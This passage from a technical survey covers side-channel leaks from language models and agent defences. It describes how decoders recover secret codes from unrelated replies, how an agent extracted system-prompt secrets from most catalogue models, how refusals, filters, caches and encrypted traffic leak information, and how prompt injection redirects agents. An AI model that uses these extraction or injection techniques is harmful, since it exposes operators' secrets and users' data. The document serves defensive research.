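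*N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*(*Z*;*T*)

queries. For a four-digit code and a 5% chance of failure, the numerator is about 11.6. The attacker therefore needs at least 12 queries if each reveals one bit, and more than 1,100 if each reveals a hundredth of a bit. Green's eight bits in 80 trials come to a tenth of a bit per trial, though he does not say how few trials would have been enough.

The bound also shows why lengthening a code protects it less against leaks than against guessing. An eight-digit code has 10,000 times as many possible values as a four-digit code but only twice as many bits. If each query leaked the same amount, the attacker would need only about twice as many queries.

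Kaneko and Baldwin tested their theory on seven models with three kinds of attack, including attempts to extract a system prompt. When the attacks adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the information each reply leaked. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Access to the model's probabilities for each token cut this to about a hundred, and access to its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

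A company could use the bound to decide how many queries to allow, but it would first have to know *I*(*Z*;*T*). Kaneko and Baldwin's method tends to underestimate the leak, so a company that relied on it could think itself safe for longer than it was.

### Four-digit codes in eight commercial models

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues measured the leak in eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026). They put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in each model's instructions and told the model to keep it secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number.

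The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks, such as producing lists of random numbers. Using examples in which they had chosen the secret themselves, they trained decoders, small models that estimate the secret from the replies. They tested the decoders on separate examples. The decoders' only input was the text that any customer would receive.

For two-digit secrets, the best decoders identified the whole number every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they succeeded 82% of the time with Opus and 44% with Gemini, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. For eight-digit secrets, the best result, with Gemini, was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% for random guessing.

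These are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues report the most successful combination of task and decoder for each model. The 82% also depended on choosing later requests based on earlier replies. With fixed requests, the figure for Opus was 44%. Adapting the requests in the same way made Gemini's results worse.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were much more resistant. Fairoze and colleagues write that the decoders did no better than chance against either model when secrets had four or more digits. That seems to refer to recovering the whole secret, since they also report that the decoders found the first digit of eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, and so for Grok too.

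A decoder that looks for a number can find it unusually easily in lists of numbers. In the main experiment, open-ended writing and conversation revealed almost nothing. But in a further test with 178 real user requests, the replies leaked a single secret digit even after the researchers had removed every digit from them. A decoder based on the meaning of the text was right 61.3% of the time for Opus, and one based on response length was right 41.3% of the time for GPT-5.4, compared with 10% by chance.

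Personal details can leak in a similar way. The researchers gave Opus varying selections of 15 details about one user and asked it to do routine writing tasks. One e-mail it wrote to a performance review committee never mentioned adoption, but the decoder correctly inferred that the context window contained a note that the user had read two books on adoption.

This decoder was much less accurate than the one for two-digit numbers. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the details that were present, compared with 8.2% for a model that looked only for details stated in the text. The test covered a single user profile, so other people's details could be easier or harder to infer.

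### Recovering a PIN from unrelated lists

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download these if the model is open. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of one open model, Qwen3-8B, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for lists of random even numbers. With the weights, they could calculate how probable a given list would be under each possible PIN.

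They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. About 20 of the remaining lists per PIN were enough to identify 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The correct PIN was among the five most likely candidates in 36 cases. By Kaneko and Baldwin's bound, a success rate of 48% requires at least 5.4 bits of information about the PIN, so the lists must have revealed at least a quarter of a bit each on average.

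The method worked less well on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. The attacker also needs the same model that produced the lists, because the other two models' probabilities were a poor guide to Qwen's lists. The attacker must also know at least roughly how the instructions were worded. The weights of most leading commercial models are secret, which rules out this method but not the decoders that Fairoze and colleagues trained on text alone.

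### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the secrecy instruction itself causes much of the leak. A model that must protect a number avoids printing it, so the number appears less often than it would by chance. They define suppression for an *N*-digit secret as

1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is the share of the *N*-digit numbers in the model's replies that match the secret. Suppression is 1 if the model never prints the secret and 0 if it prints it exactly as often as chance would predict. Sonnet 4.6 provides a simple example from a different experiment, in which it wrote stories while hiding a secret word. At least ten of its 15 stories were set in a lighthouse, but the story for which the secret word was "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room.

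The best evidence comes from a test that put several numbers in the context window and protected only one. The decoders found the protected number far more often than chance in the four models that leaked clearly, but did no better than chance in the others. Opus printed the protected number two to 11 times less often than the unprotected ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never printed it.

Stronger warnings also made some models leak more. When a long, formal policy protected a two-digit number, the decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right. When the instruction was one short sentence, the decoder got 5% right, which is below chance. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini avoided the number almost completely and leaked it under every wording.

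Across all eight models, the ones that suppressed the secret most tended to leak most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation mainly reflects the gap between the leaky and resistant models, so it is weaker evidence than 0.95 suggests. Opus suppressed the secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

The decoder for Gemini found the first digit of eight-digit secrets every time. Avoiding the exact secret can't fully explain this result. A list of random eight-digit numbers omits nearly all of the 100 million possible values, so the absence of one of them reveals almost nothing. The secret must therefore also change how often the model prints other numbers, such as those that start with the same digit.

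Holtzman and West (2026) ran the experiment with the lighthouse stories in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. They gave models a secret word and asked for a short story, and none of the stories contained the word. A second model, the reader, then picked which of two stories was written with a given word as the secret, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the writer was told only not to mention or hint at the word, the reader was right 78% of the time for Opus 4.6. When the writer was told to avoid every association with the word, the reader was right only 25% of the time for Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. The writers avoided the secret so thoroughly that the reader usually picked the wrong story, so an attacker who knows this can reverse the reader's answer and usually be right.

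Holtzman and West also found that models leak a word they are given even when they aren't told to hide it. In that case, the reader was right at least 97% of the time for four of the five main models, which steered their writing toward the word instead of away from it.

This may explain an apparently conflicting result from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found that stricter instructions reduced the leak. Their method identified which of four PINs Qwen3-8B held, or that it held none, 79.2% of the time under an ordinary secrecy instruction. A warning that someone would audit the output for leaks lowered this to 44.0%, where chance is 20%. Qwen seems to have been biased toward producing its secret, since the PIN appeared in about 2% of its lists of ten even numbers, compared with at most 0.2% expected by chance. A stricter instruction would then first reduce this bias, whereas in a model that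 already avoids the secret it would only increase the avoidance.

### What the attacker must know

Fairoze and colleagues state that the 82% result depends on two assumptions. The attacker must know the secret's length, because each decoder produces a fixed number of digits. This is realistic for a PIN but less so for an arbitrary password. The instructions must also name the value to protect. A general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid, so the decoder has nothing to find.

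The attacker does not need the exact wording of the instructions. Decoders trained with one wording still worked with others, as long as the new wording made the model suppress the number.

Real context windows also contain much more than a code. When the researchers put a two-digit secret in a memory file among many other numbers, exact recovery from GPT-5.4 fell from 49% to 1%. The other numbers did not protect the secret in Gemini 3.1 Pro, where exact recovery was 54% without them and 60% with them.

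### Refusals that fail and refusals that inform

An attacker may not need a side channel. In October 2026, a project called Nevan tested whether models would state a secret in their instructions outright. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that an AI agent guided by a researcher obtained the secret from 296 of the 363 models in a commercial catalogue. Fifty models did not disclose it, and the team discarded the other 17, mostly because it could not test them with text.

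The secret was a meaningless string of 16 characters, so a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. A model counted as failing if it disclosed the secret once, so the study does not measure how often each model would fail. The 50 models that withstood these attempts may still fail against others. Many of the 50 were recent, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that newer models are better at refusing.

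Six of the eight models that Fairoze and colleagues examined were also in the catalogue, but they rank differently in the two studies. GPT-5.4 nano resisted the decoders best but disclosed its secret to the Nevan agent. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never disclosed its secret, although Gemini was among the leakiest models in the decoder tests. A company that chooses a model because it reliably refuses to state secrets may therefore get one that leaks more in its ordinary replies.

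A model can reveal part of a secret by refusing a request. Serpa and colleagues compared harmless requests that contained a three-character fragment of the secret with harmless requests that did not. MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 of 20 requests with the fragment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. All three models accepted every request without it. For the first two, a refusal was therefore evidence that the request contained part of the secret, much as a padding error is evidence about one byte in a padding oracle attack. This was a small side experiment, and the team did not obtain MiMo's secret.

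### Changing the model or its output

Fairoze and colleagues argue that an effective defence must make a model's replies nearly independent of the protected value. For a four-digit code, developers could train the model to print the code exactly as often as any other number. The model would then have to print the code occasionally, which conflicts with the instruction never to do so. A filter that blocked every reply containing the code would bring back some of the avoidance that helps reveal it.

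Nobody can list all the possible values of a secret in ordinary language, and Fairoze and colleagues don't know whether training on many examples would generalise to new ones. In the one model they followed through its development, OLMo-3-32B-Think, later training increased the leakage. A two-digit secret holds 6.64 bits, and the average uncertainty left after decoding fell from 2.91 bits in the untuned version to 1.37 bits in the final version. The untuned version already leaked a good deal, so training to follow instructions is not the only cause.

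A developer can instead add random noise to the model's choice of tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered four of six PINs from Qwen3-8B without noise, one of six with moderate noise on its number tokens, and none with strong noise. But they ran the model at lower numerical precision in the noisy tests, so the noise may not account for the whole difference. The noise also raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on ordinary text by 6% at the moderate level and 24% at the strong level. Attackers can average out moderate noise by collecting more replies, as they could with random delays in TLS.

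Making replies less varied can help too. Kaneko and Baldwin found that less random output leaked less. When Bhardwaj and colleagues restricted the lists to numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen produced nearly identical lists and detection fell to chance. Holtzman and West found no leak in short jokes, because some models told the same joke whatever the secret was. A fixed format leaves little for the secret to influence, rather than hiding its influence under unrelated variation as noise does. It suits appointment confirmations but not an assistant that has to write reports.

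Holtzman and West also told models to concentrate on a decoy word. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy on the real secret dropped to chance, and the decoy leaked instead. The decoy partly protected the secret in other models, but not in Sonnet.

### Limiting queries or removing the secret

Limiting queries works best when each reply leaks little. If each reply reveals a quarter of a bit, an attacker needs at least 47 replies for a 95% chance of identifying a four-digit code, so a company could cut off a suspicious user before then or change the code regularly. But the limit has to apply to the combined total of replies sent to everyone who might share them, and an assistant that writes to many outsiders may exceed it in ordinary use.

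The limit also doesn't slow the attacker's preparation, because the decoders learn from the public version of the model. Preparing the four-digit attack on Opus took 200,000 queries, which would have cost about $5,000 at August 2026 prices. The attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against every company that runs the same model.

The dependable defence, which Serpa and colleagues also recommend, is to keep the secret out of the context window. If the model never receives the door code, its replies can't depend on it, however many an attacker collects. When a visitor types a code into the office assistant, ordinary software can compare it with the stored code and send the model only the result. That software is still an oracle, since each answer rules out at least one code, but it can lock the visitor out after a few wrong attempts. Similarly, a tool can store and use the password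 for an outside service without showing it to the model.

This works for passwords and keys because the model does not need to read them. But an assistant has to read a calendar to schedule meetings, and a medical record to summarise it. For such data, a company can limit each task to the records it requires and keep outsiders from seeing the replies. The company also has to secure the search indexes and caches around the model, which can leak data that never enters the context window.

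## What do search indexes, filters and caches around the model reveal?

A model's developers surround it with software that searches document collections, blocks certain outputs and stores earlier work for reuse. All of these can leak secrets, even if the model's outputs reveal none. In some cases, someone watching the network can learn something without using the assistant.

### Confirming that a document is in the index

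Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. The company first builds a search index of its documents. When a user asks a question *q*, the software scores each document *d* for relevance and selects the best *k*:

*D*ₖ(*q*) = the *k* documents with the highest score(*q*, *d*)

A retrieval system adds text from a search index to the context window, and the model bases its answer on that text. This makes invented answers less common and lets a company update what the assistant knows without retraining the model.

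An assistant can answer detailed questions about a document in its index, but if the document is not there, it will probably give a vaguer answer or say it does not know. Anyone who has a copy of a document and can question the assistant can therefore test whether the document is in the index, which researchers call membership inference. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that this works even if the assistant does not quote the document. A document's presence alone can be sensitive, for example if it is a patient's record in a clinic's index or a draft contract in a competitor's.

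Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, measured how reliable such a test can be. They built retrieval systems from three public collections of medical and scientific papers, each with 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 left out, and tried four open models. For each document they asked five ordinary-looking questions about its contents. A separate small model then checked whether the answers followed from the document. If *E*ᵢ is 1 when answer *i* contains a statement that the document supports, and *R*ᵢ is 1 when the assistant says it does not know, the document's score is

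(1/5) Σ (*E*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ)

A high score suggests that the document is in the index. With the threshold set so that 1% of absent documents were wrongly flagged as present, the test detected 31% to 91% of the documents in the index, depending on the model and the collection. Asking the questions and scoring the answers cost at most about $0.0002 per document. When the researchers switched retrieval off and asked the same questions, the scores were no better than chance, so the signal came from the index.

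Even with a 1% false-positive rate, many of an attacker's hits can be wrong when few of the candidate documents are present. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 documents and the company has ten of them. At the best detection rate, the attacker would find about nine, along with about ten false alarms. The attacker also needs some documents already known to be present or absent to set the threshold. *DCMI* (2025) notes that a search also returns documents that merely resemble the target, which makes the signal less reliable. If the company has twenty versions of the same contract, the attacker might learn only that it has some version.

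The defences that Nguyen and colleagues tried either had little effect or seriously disrupted ordinary use. Without a defence, a document in the medical index scored higher than an absent one 99% of the time with the most exposed model. Adding random noise to the output, which also makes answers worse, reduced this to 91%. A detector for questions unusually close to a single document flagged between 45% and 99% of the attack questions, but also between 52% and 88% of ordinary ones. GPT-4, used as a detector, raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the attack questions.

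A workplace assistant can do better by searching only the documents that the person asking may read. A forbidden document then has no more influence on the answer than a missing one, but the index must keep up with every change in permissions. Restricting the search this way does not help a public service such as Ada Health's symptom checker, which answers everyone from a clinical knowledge base that its users cannot see. The operator of such a service should assume that users can find out which documents are in the knowledge base. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any commercial system, but they describe the leak as a structural property of retrieval, not a bug that a vendor could patch.

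### A filter that confirms what it blocks

Some AI services block any output that matches an entry on a list of protected text. If the office assistant has a filter for its door code, a blocked reply can confirm a guess at the code. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea and compared it to the error messages that undermine encryption.

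They studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. Let *F* be the set of sequences that an exact filter blocks. If the system outputs a sequence *x*, then

*x* ∉ *F*

so *x* was not in the training data. The reverse is harder to establish, because the model may simply have had no reason to produce *x*. But if the model would otherwise have produced it, its absence shows that the filter stepped in. Any user of the service can observe this.

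GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a filter of this kind that users could turn on or off. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it with code added to a popular open-source project on different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could still produce all the tested code from after October 2021, so GitHub had probably last collected training data that month. The filter also seemed to block near matches, which caused some errors but did not hide the date. The researchers considered the experiment low-risk because the training code was already public. They mention no fix by GitHub in their ethics discussion.

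In a simulation, researchers added a filter containing 1,000 private keys to GPT-Neo, a family of open models that had never seen the keys. They recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter by testing possible continuations one token at a time, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. Training the models with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example, would not have helped, because the filter consults the protected text directly.

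Removing the filter would stop this leak, but the model could then reproduce licensed code or personal data it had memorised. A developer can instead delete passwords and keys from the training data before building the filter, since a filter cannot confirm text that is not on its list. In 2026, Serpa and colleagues used fragments of a secret to obtain refusals from a model. Those refusals are a similar leak, except that the model did the blocking itself.

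Filters on incoming requests can reveal what other users have submitted. One published defence for image classifiers rejected any image too similar to one that any user had already submitted, so that attackers couldn't escape detection by spreading their work over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it with 1,000 images that stood in for earlier users' submissions and 1,000 that had not been submitted. The rejections correctly showed which group each image belonged to. Keeping a separate history for each user would stop the leak, but an attacker with many accounts could then evade the defence.

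### Caches shared between customers

A model processes a prompt by computing intermediate results for each token, and in most chat models these depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can therefore store the results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. This technique, called prompt caching, saves computing time and makes the first word of the reply arrive sooner.

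If customers share a cache, one customer can time a reply and learn that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters from one account and prompts with the same beginnings from another, then compared 250 response times for the matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was among the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for use in search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation.

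The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI had fixed its shared cache by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI now says that organisations do not share prompt caches. Anthropic's current documentation, *Prompt caching*, says the same, and adds that on several platforms each workspace within an organisation has its own cache. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic separates caches only by organisation, so a company that wants a separate cache for its legal department there may need a second organisation.

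Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users and keeps most of the benefit of caching, because strangers rarely send long prompts that begin identically. It is a form of context binding, applied to stored work instead of a ciphertext. Turning caching off would be expensive. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 but $0.20 if they come from the cache, and OpenAI offers discounts of up to 95%. A provider could also delay cached replies until they took as long as the others. This would still save computing time, but customers would lose the extra speed.

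### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper on the network between a user and a chatbot sees only encrypted traffic, but can measure the size and timing of each packet. Most chatbots send their replies a few words at a time as the model produces them. Modern encryption hides the words but not their length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

where *C* is a constant. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the resulting pattern without having an account with the chatbot.

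In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals what a conversation is about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic. The classifiers could usually do this from packet sizes alone.

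They then projected the results to a setting where about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, an observer could pick out a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those, the observer could pick out half.

This projection goes further than the data can support. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, the experiment could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. If an observer caught a fifth of the targets at that rate, only about 17% of the conversations they flagged would be about money laundering. The unrelated questions also came from a general question-and-answer site, so the test does not show that a classifier could distinguish money laundering from a similar topic such as tax evasion. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, their classifiers improved with more data, and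 a government could collect far more than they did.

They tested three repairs on versions of GPT-4o mini, where the repairs worked less well than on many other models. The scores below combine how many target conversations the classifier found with how often it was right. A perfect score is 100%.

| Repair | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per message |
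| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The scores are still high after the repairs, but target conversations made up almost half of the traffic collected for the main experiment, which made them much easier to find than they would be in real life. For one model in that experiment, with a score of 93.4% and no repair, projected precision was only 2.3% when the observer wanted to find a tenth of the target conversations, but 100% for a twentieth. Microsoft, where both researchers work, says in its summary *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the random text added on its Azure service reduces the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. That is plausible for the classifiers the researchers tested, but a better classifier could make the attack a practical risk again.

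OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never responded. Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that sends each reply all at once.

### Which signals can reveal a whole text?

A padding oracle can reveal a whole message because the attacker can check each byte separately and repeat the check without affecting the result. The filter in the private-key simulation also allowed separate, repeatable checks, so the attacker could recover most of the keys even though each response confirmed only one guess.

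Gu and colleagues could not do the same with a shared cache by extending a guessed prompt one token at a time. One additional cached token changed the response time too little for them to detect reliably. They also could not simply repeat the measurement, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache and makes the next reply faster. They warn that the attack may be easier if most of the prompt is a known form with a few personal details filled in.

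An attacker using membership inference must already have a copy of the document, so the attack does not reconstruct it. The observer in Whisper Leak cannot query the model and learns only whether a conversation is likely to be about a topic chosen in advance.

Other attacks on network traffic have recovered text, however. McDonald and Bar Or report that in 2024 Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from packet sizes and used a language model to reconstruct plausible replies. Cloudflare responded by adding random padding. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the summary of a study of speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them. Correct guesses let the system send more tokens at once, which changes the traffic. When the system drew its guesses from a store of confidential text, the researchers could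 extract that text at more than 25 tokens per second. They tested research prototypes and a widely used serving program, and proposed padding the packets and grouping tokens before sending them.

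## Which designs take the decision away from the model?

When a language model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In Gallo's notation, if *S*ₜ is the set of parties whose text is in the context window at step *t*, the model may use only the privileges in

*P*ₜ = ⋂ Priv(*s*), for all *s* ∈ *S*ₜ

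Suppose the office assistant opens a stranger's e-mail. The stranger cannot open the company's files or send mail from the employee's account, so from then on the assistant cannot either. It can still summarise the message for the employee, since a misleading summary would let the stranger do little more than a misleading message would. It can also work on the employee's files in a fresh context window without the stranger's text. But if a customer writes to ask for a delivery date, the assistant cannot look it up in those files and reply.

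The rule limits what the assistant does next but doesn't remove what it has already read. If the contract is in the context window when the stranger's e-mail arrives, an injected instruction could still make the assistant put the contract's text into an image address in the summary, as in EchoLeak. The software therefore has to clear the context window before it opens outside mail. Some newer designs recover part of the lost work by keeping strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions.

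### A plan that a stranger's text cannot change

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
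2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed form, such as an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer and labels it with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything the program computes from the answer inherits those labels.
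5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the e-mail, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the reminder there. The privileged model never sees the e-mail, so nothing in it can add steps to the plan.

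An attacker who wrote the e-mail can still corrupt the second step by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the two models in 2023, but without labels that record where data came from, so his design would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the e-mail, and its policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the software can ask the user to approve the message. It will also ask about Bob's real address if that is new, because both addresses have the same label.

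CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", and its developers call the labels capabilities. Hardy's capabilities grant access to a resource, whereas CaMeL's labels describe a piece of data, and the policy decides what the program may do with that data.

### CaMeL's results

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It also has 36 attacker's goals, which it combines with the user tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on three of the four settings:

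| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

The attack rates come from a fixed set of attacks. A second set, which the benchmark generated automatically, succeeded just as often against CaMeL. The protection is strong, but with two of the models, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

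Better planning could recover some of these tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it, CaMeLoT, on all 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 tasks, both systems failed because the plan did not accomplish what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In another 17, both blocked the plan for violating a policy, and a stronger model would help only if it could find a permitted way to do the task.

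CaMeL gives less protection against false data than against injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that false data misled CaMeL in its normal mode 23.1% of the time and an unprotected agent 49.1% of the time. Injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same unprotected agent, so a model that has learned to ignore injected instructions may still be misled by false data.

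*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a simulated smart lock. A homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access and said her ID was in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, and CaMeL followed its plan correctly but gave access to the wrong person. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the daughter out unless the software could verify who had written each part of the message.

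Data must also keep its labels when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested teams of agents on 949 attacked tasks per model. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced successful attacks to near zero, and every remaining attack relied on data losing its label between agents. No attack succeeded when the data kept its labels.

### Choosing one action at a time

CaMeL's privileged model must plan in advance for every way a task might unfold. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES instead lets the model choose each action after seeing some of the results of the last one.

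Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label records whether it is trusted, and the confidentiality label can list who may read it. If the software combines *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context window's, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. The model can therefore forward an e-mail without reading it.

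Two rules govern the tool calls. A consequential action is allowed only if the model chose it in a trusted context. A call that sends data *a* to a set of recipients *R* also requires

*R* ⊆ readers(*a*)

In the office example, the stranger's e-mail would stay in a variable, so it could not prompt the assistant to send the contract. If the planning model opened the variable, its context would become untrusted and the first rule would stop the assistant from sending the contract. The second rule would also stop it, since the stranger is not among the contract's readers. A company whose employees often send contracts to outsiders could drop the second rule and treat any release prompted by a trusted request as intentional.

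FIDES can also pass a little untrusted information to the planning model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three e-mails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model calls a quarantined model, which reads the e-mails and returns yes or no. The planning model receives the answer and decides whether to continue. If it continues, the quarantined model extracts the date and the participants into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot put a new instruction in it, because the answer can only be yes or no.

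Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES's variables but no policies, 21 succeeded, about as many as with a defence that merely had the model select the tools it needed in advance. With the policies, none did. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
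|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding the policies to an ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so FIDES's variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks under those policies. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with policies. Travel was the exception because its policies allowed many tools even after the agent had read outside text, so hiding that text helped little, and because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

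### Rules about the path between tools

CaMeL and FIDES label individual values and change how the model plans. SEAgent, a framework Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, labels whole tools, agents and databases, and leaves planning to the model. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program, whatever permissions it already has.

SEAgent records each task as a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with arrows showing where information passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths to that tool. One rule blocks any path from an unverified outside source to a tool that writes data or performs an action of moderate or high sensitivity.

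In one of their examples, a user installs a web browser agent from an unverified source, and it asks the trusted smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has the authority to do so and would become a confused deputy. SEAgent sees the path

browser agent → lock agent → unlock door

and blocks the last step, because the path begins with an unverified agent. The lock agent does not need to recognise the request as malicious.

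On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank, where it made about as many correct tool calls as the unprotected agent and raised only two false alarms. This loss is much smaller than CaMeL's or FIDES's, but the result may not carry over to AgentDojo, where many tasks require an agent to read outside text and then act on it. The rule against paths from outside sources would block many such tasks if the operator labelled their sources as unverified.

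SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, the opposite of ScopeGate's default. This makes it easier to add to an existing system, but a dangerous path that nobody anticipated stays open.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is one instance of a broader approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

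| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests the developers did not foresee, and any step that depends on a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into independent pieces |
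| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planning model handles only references to the results | Planning based on the content itself |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps it cannot predict |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on details of the prompt |

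The first five designs protect mainly against outside data, while the last protects against the user's own prompt. For example, a customer may try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The software can turn the request into a database query, delete the customer's words and have the model write its answer from the query's results alone.

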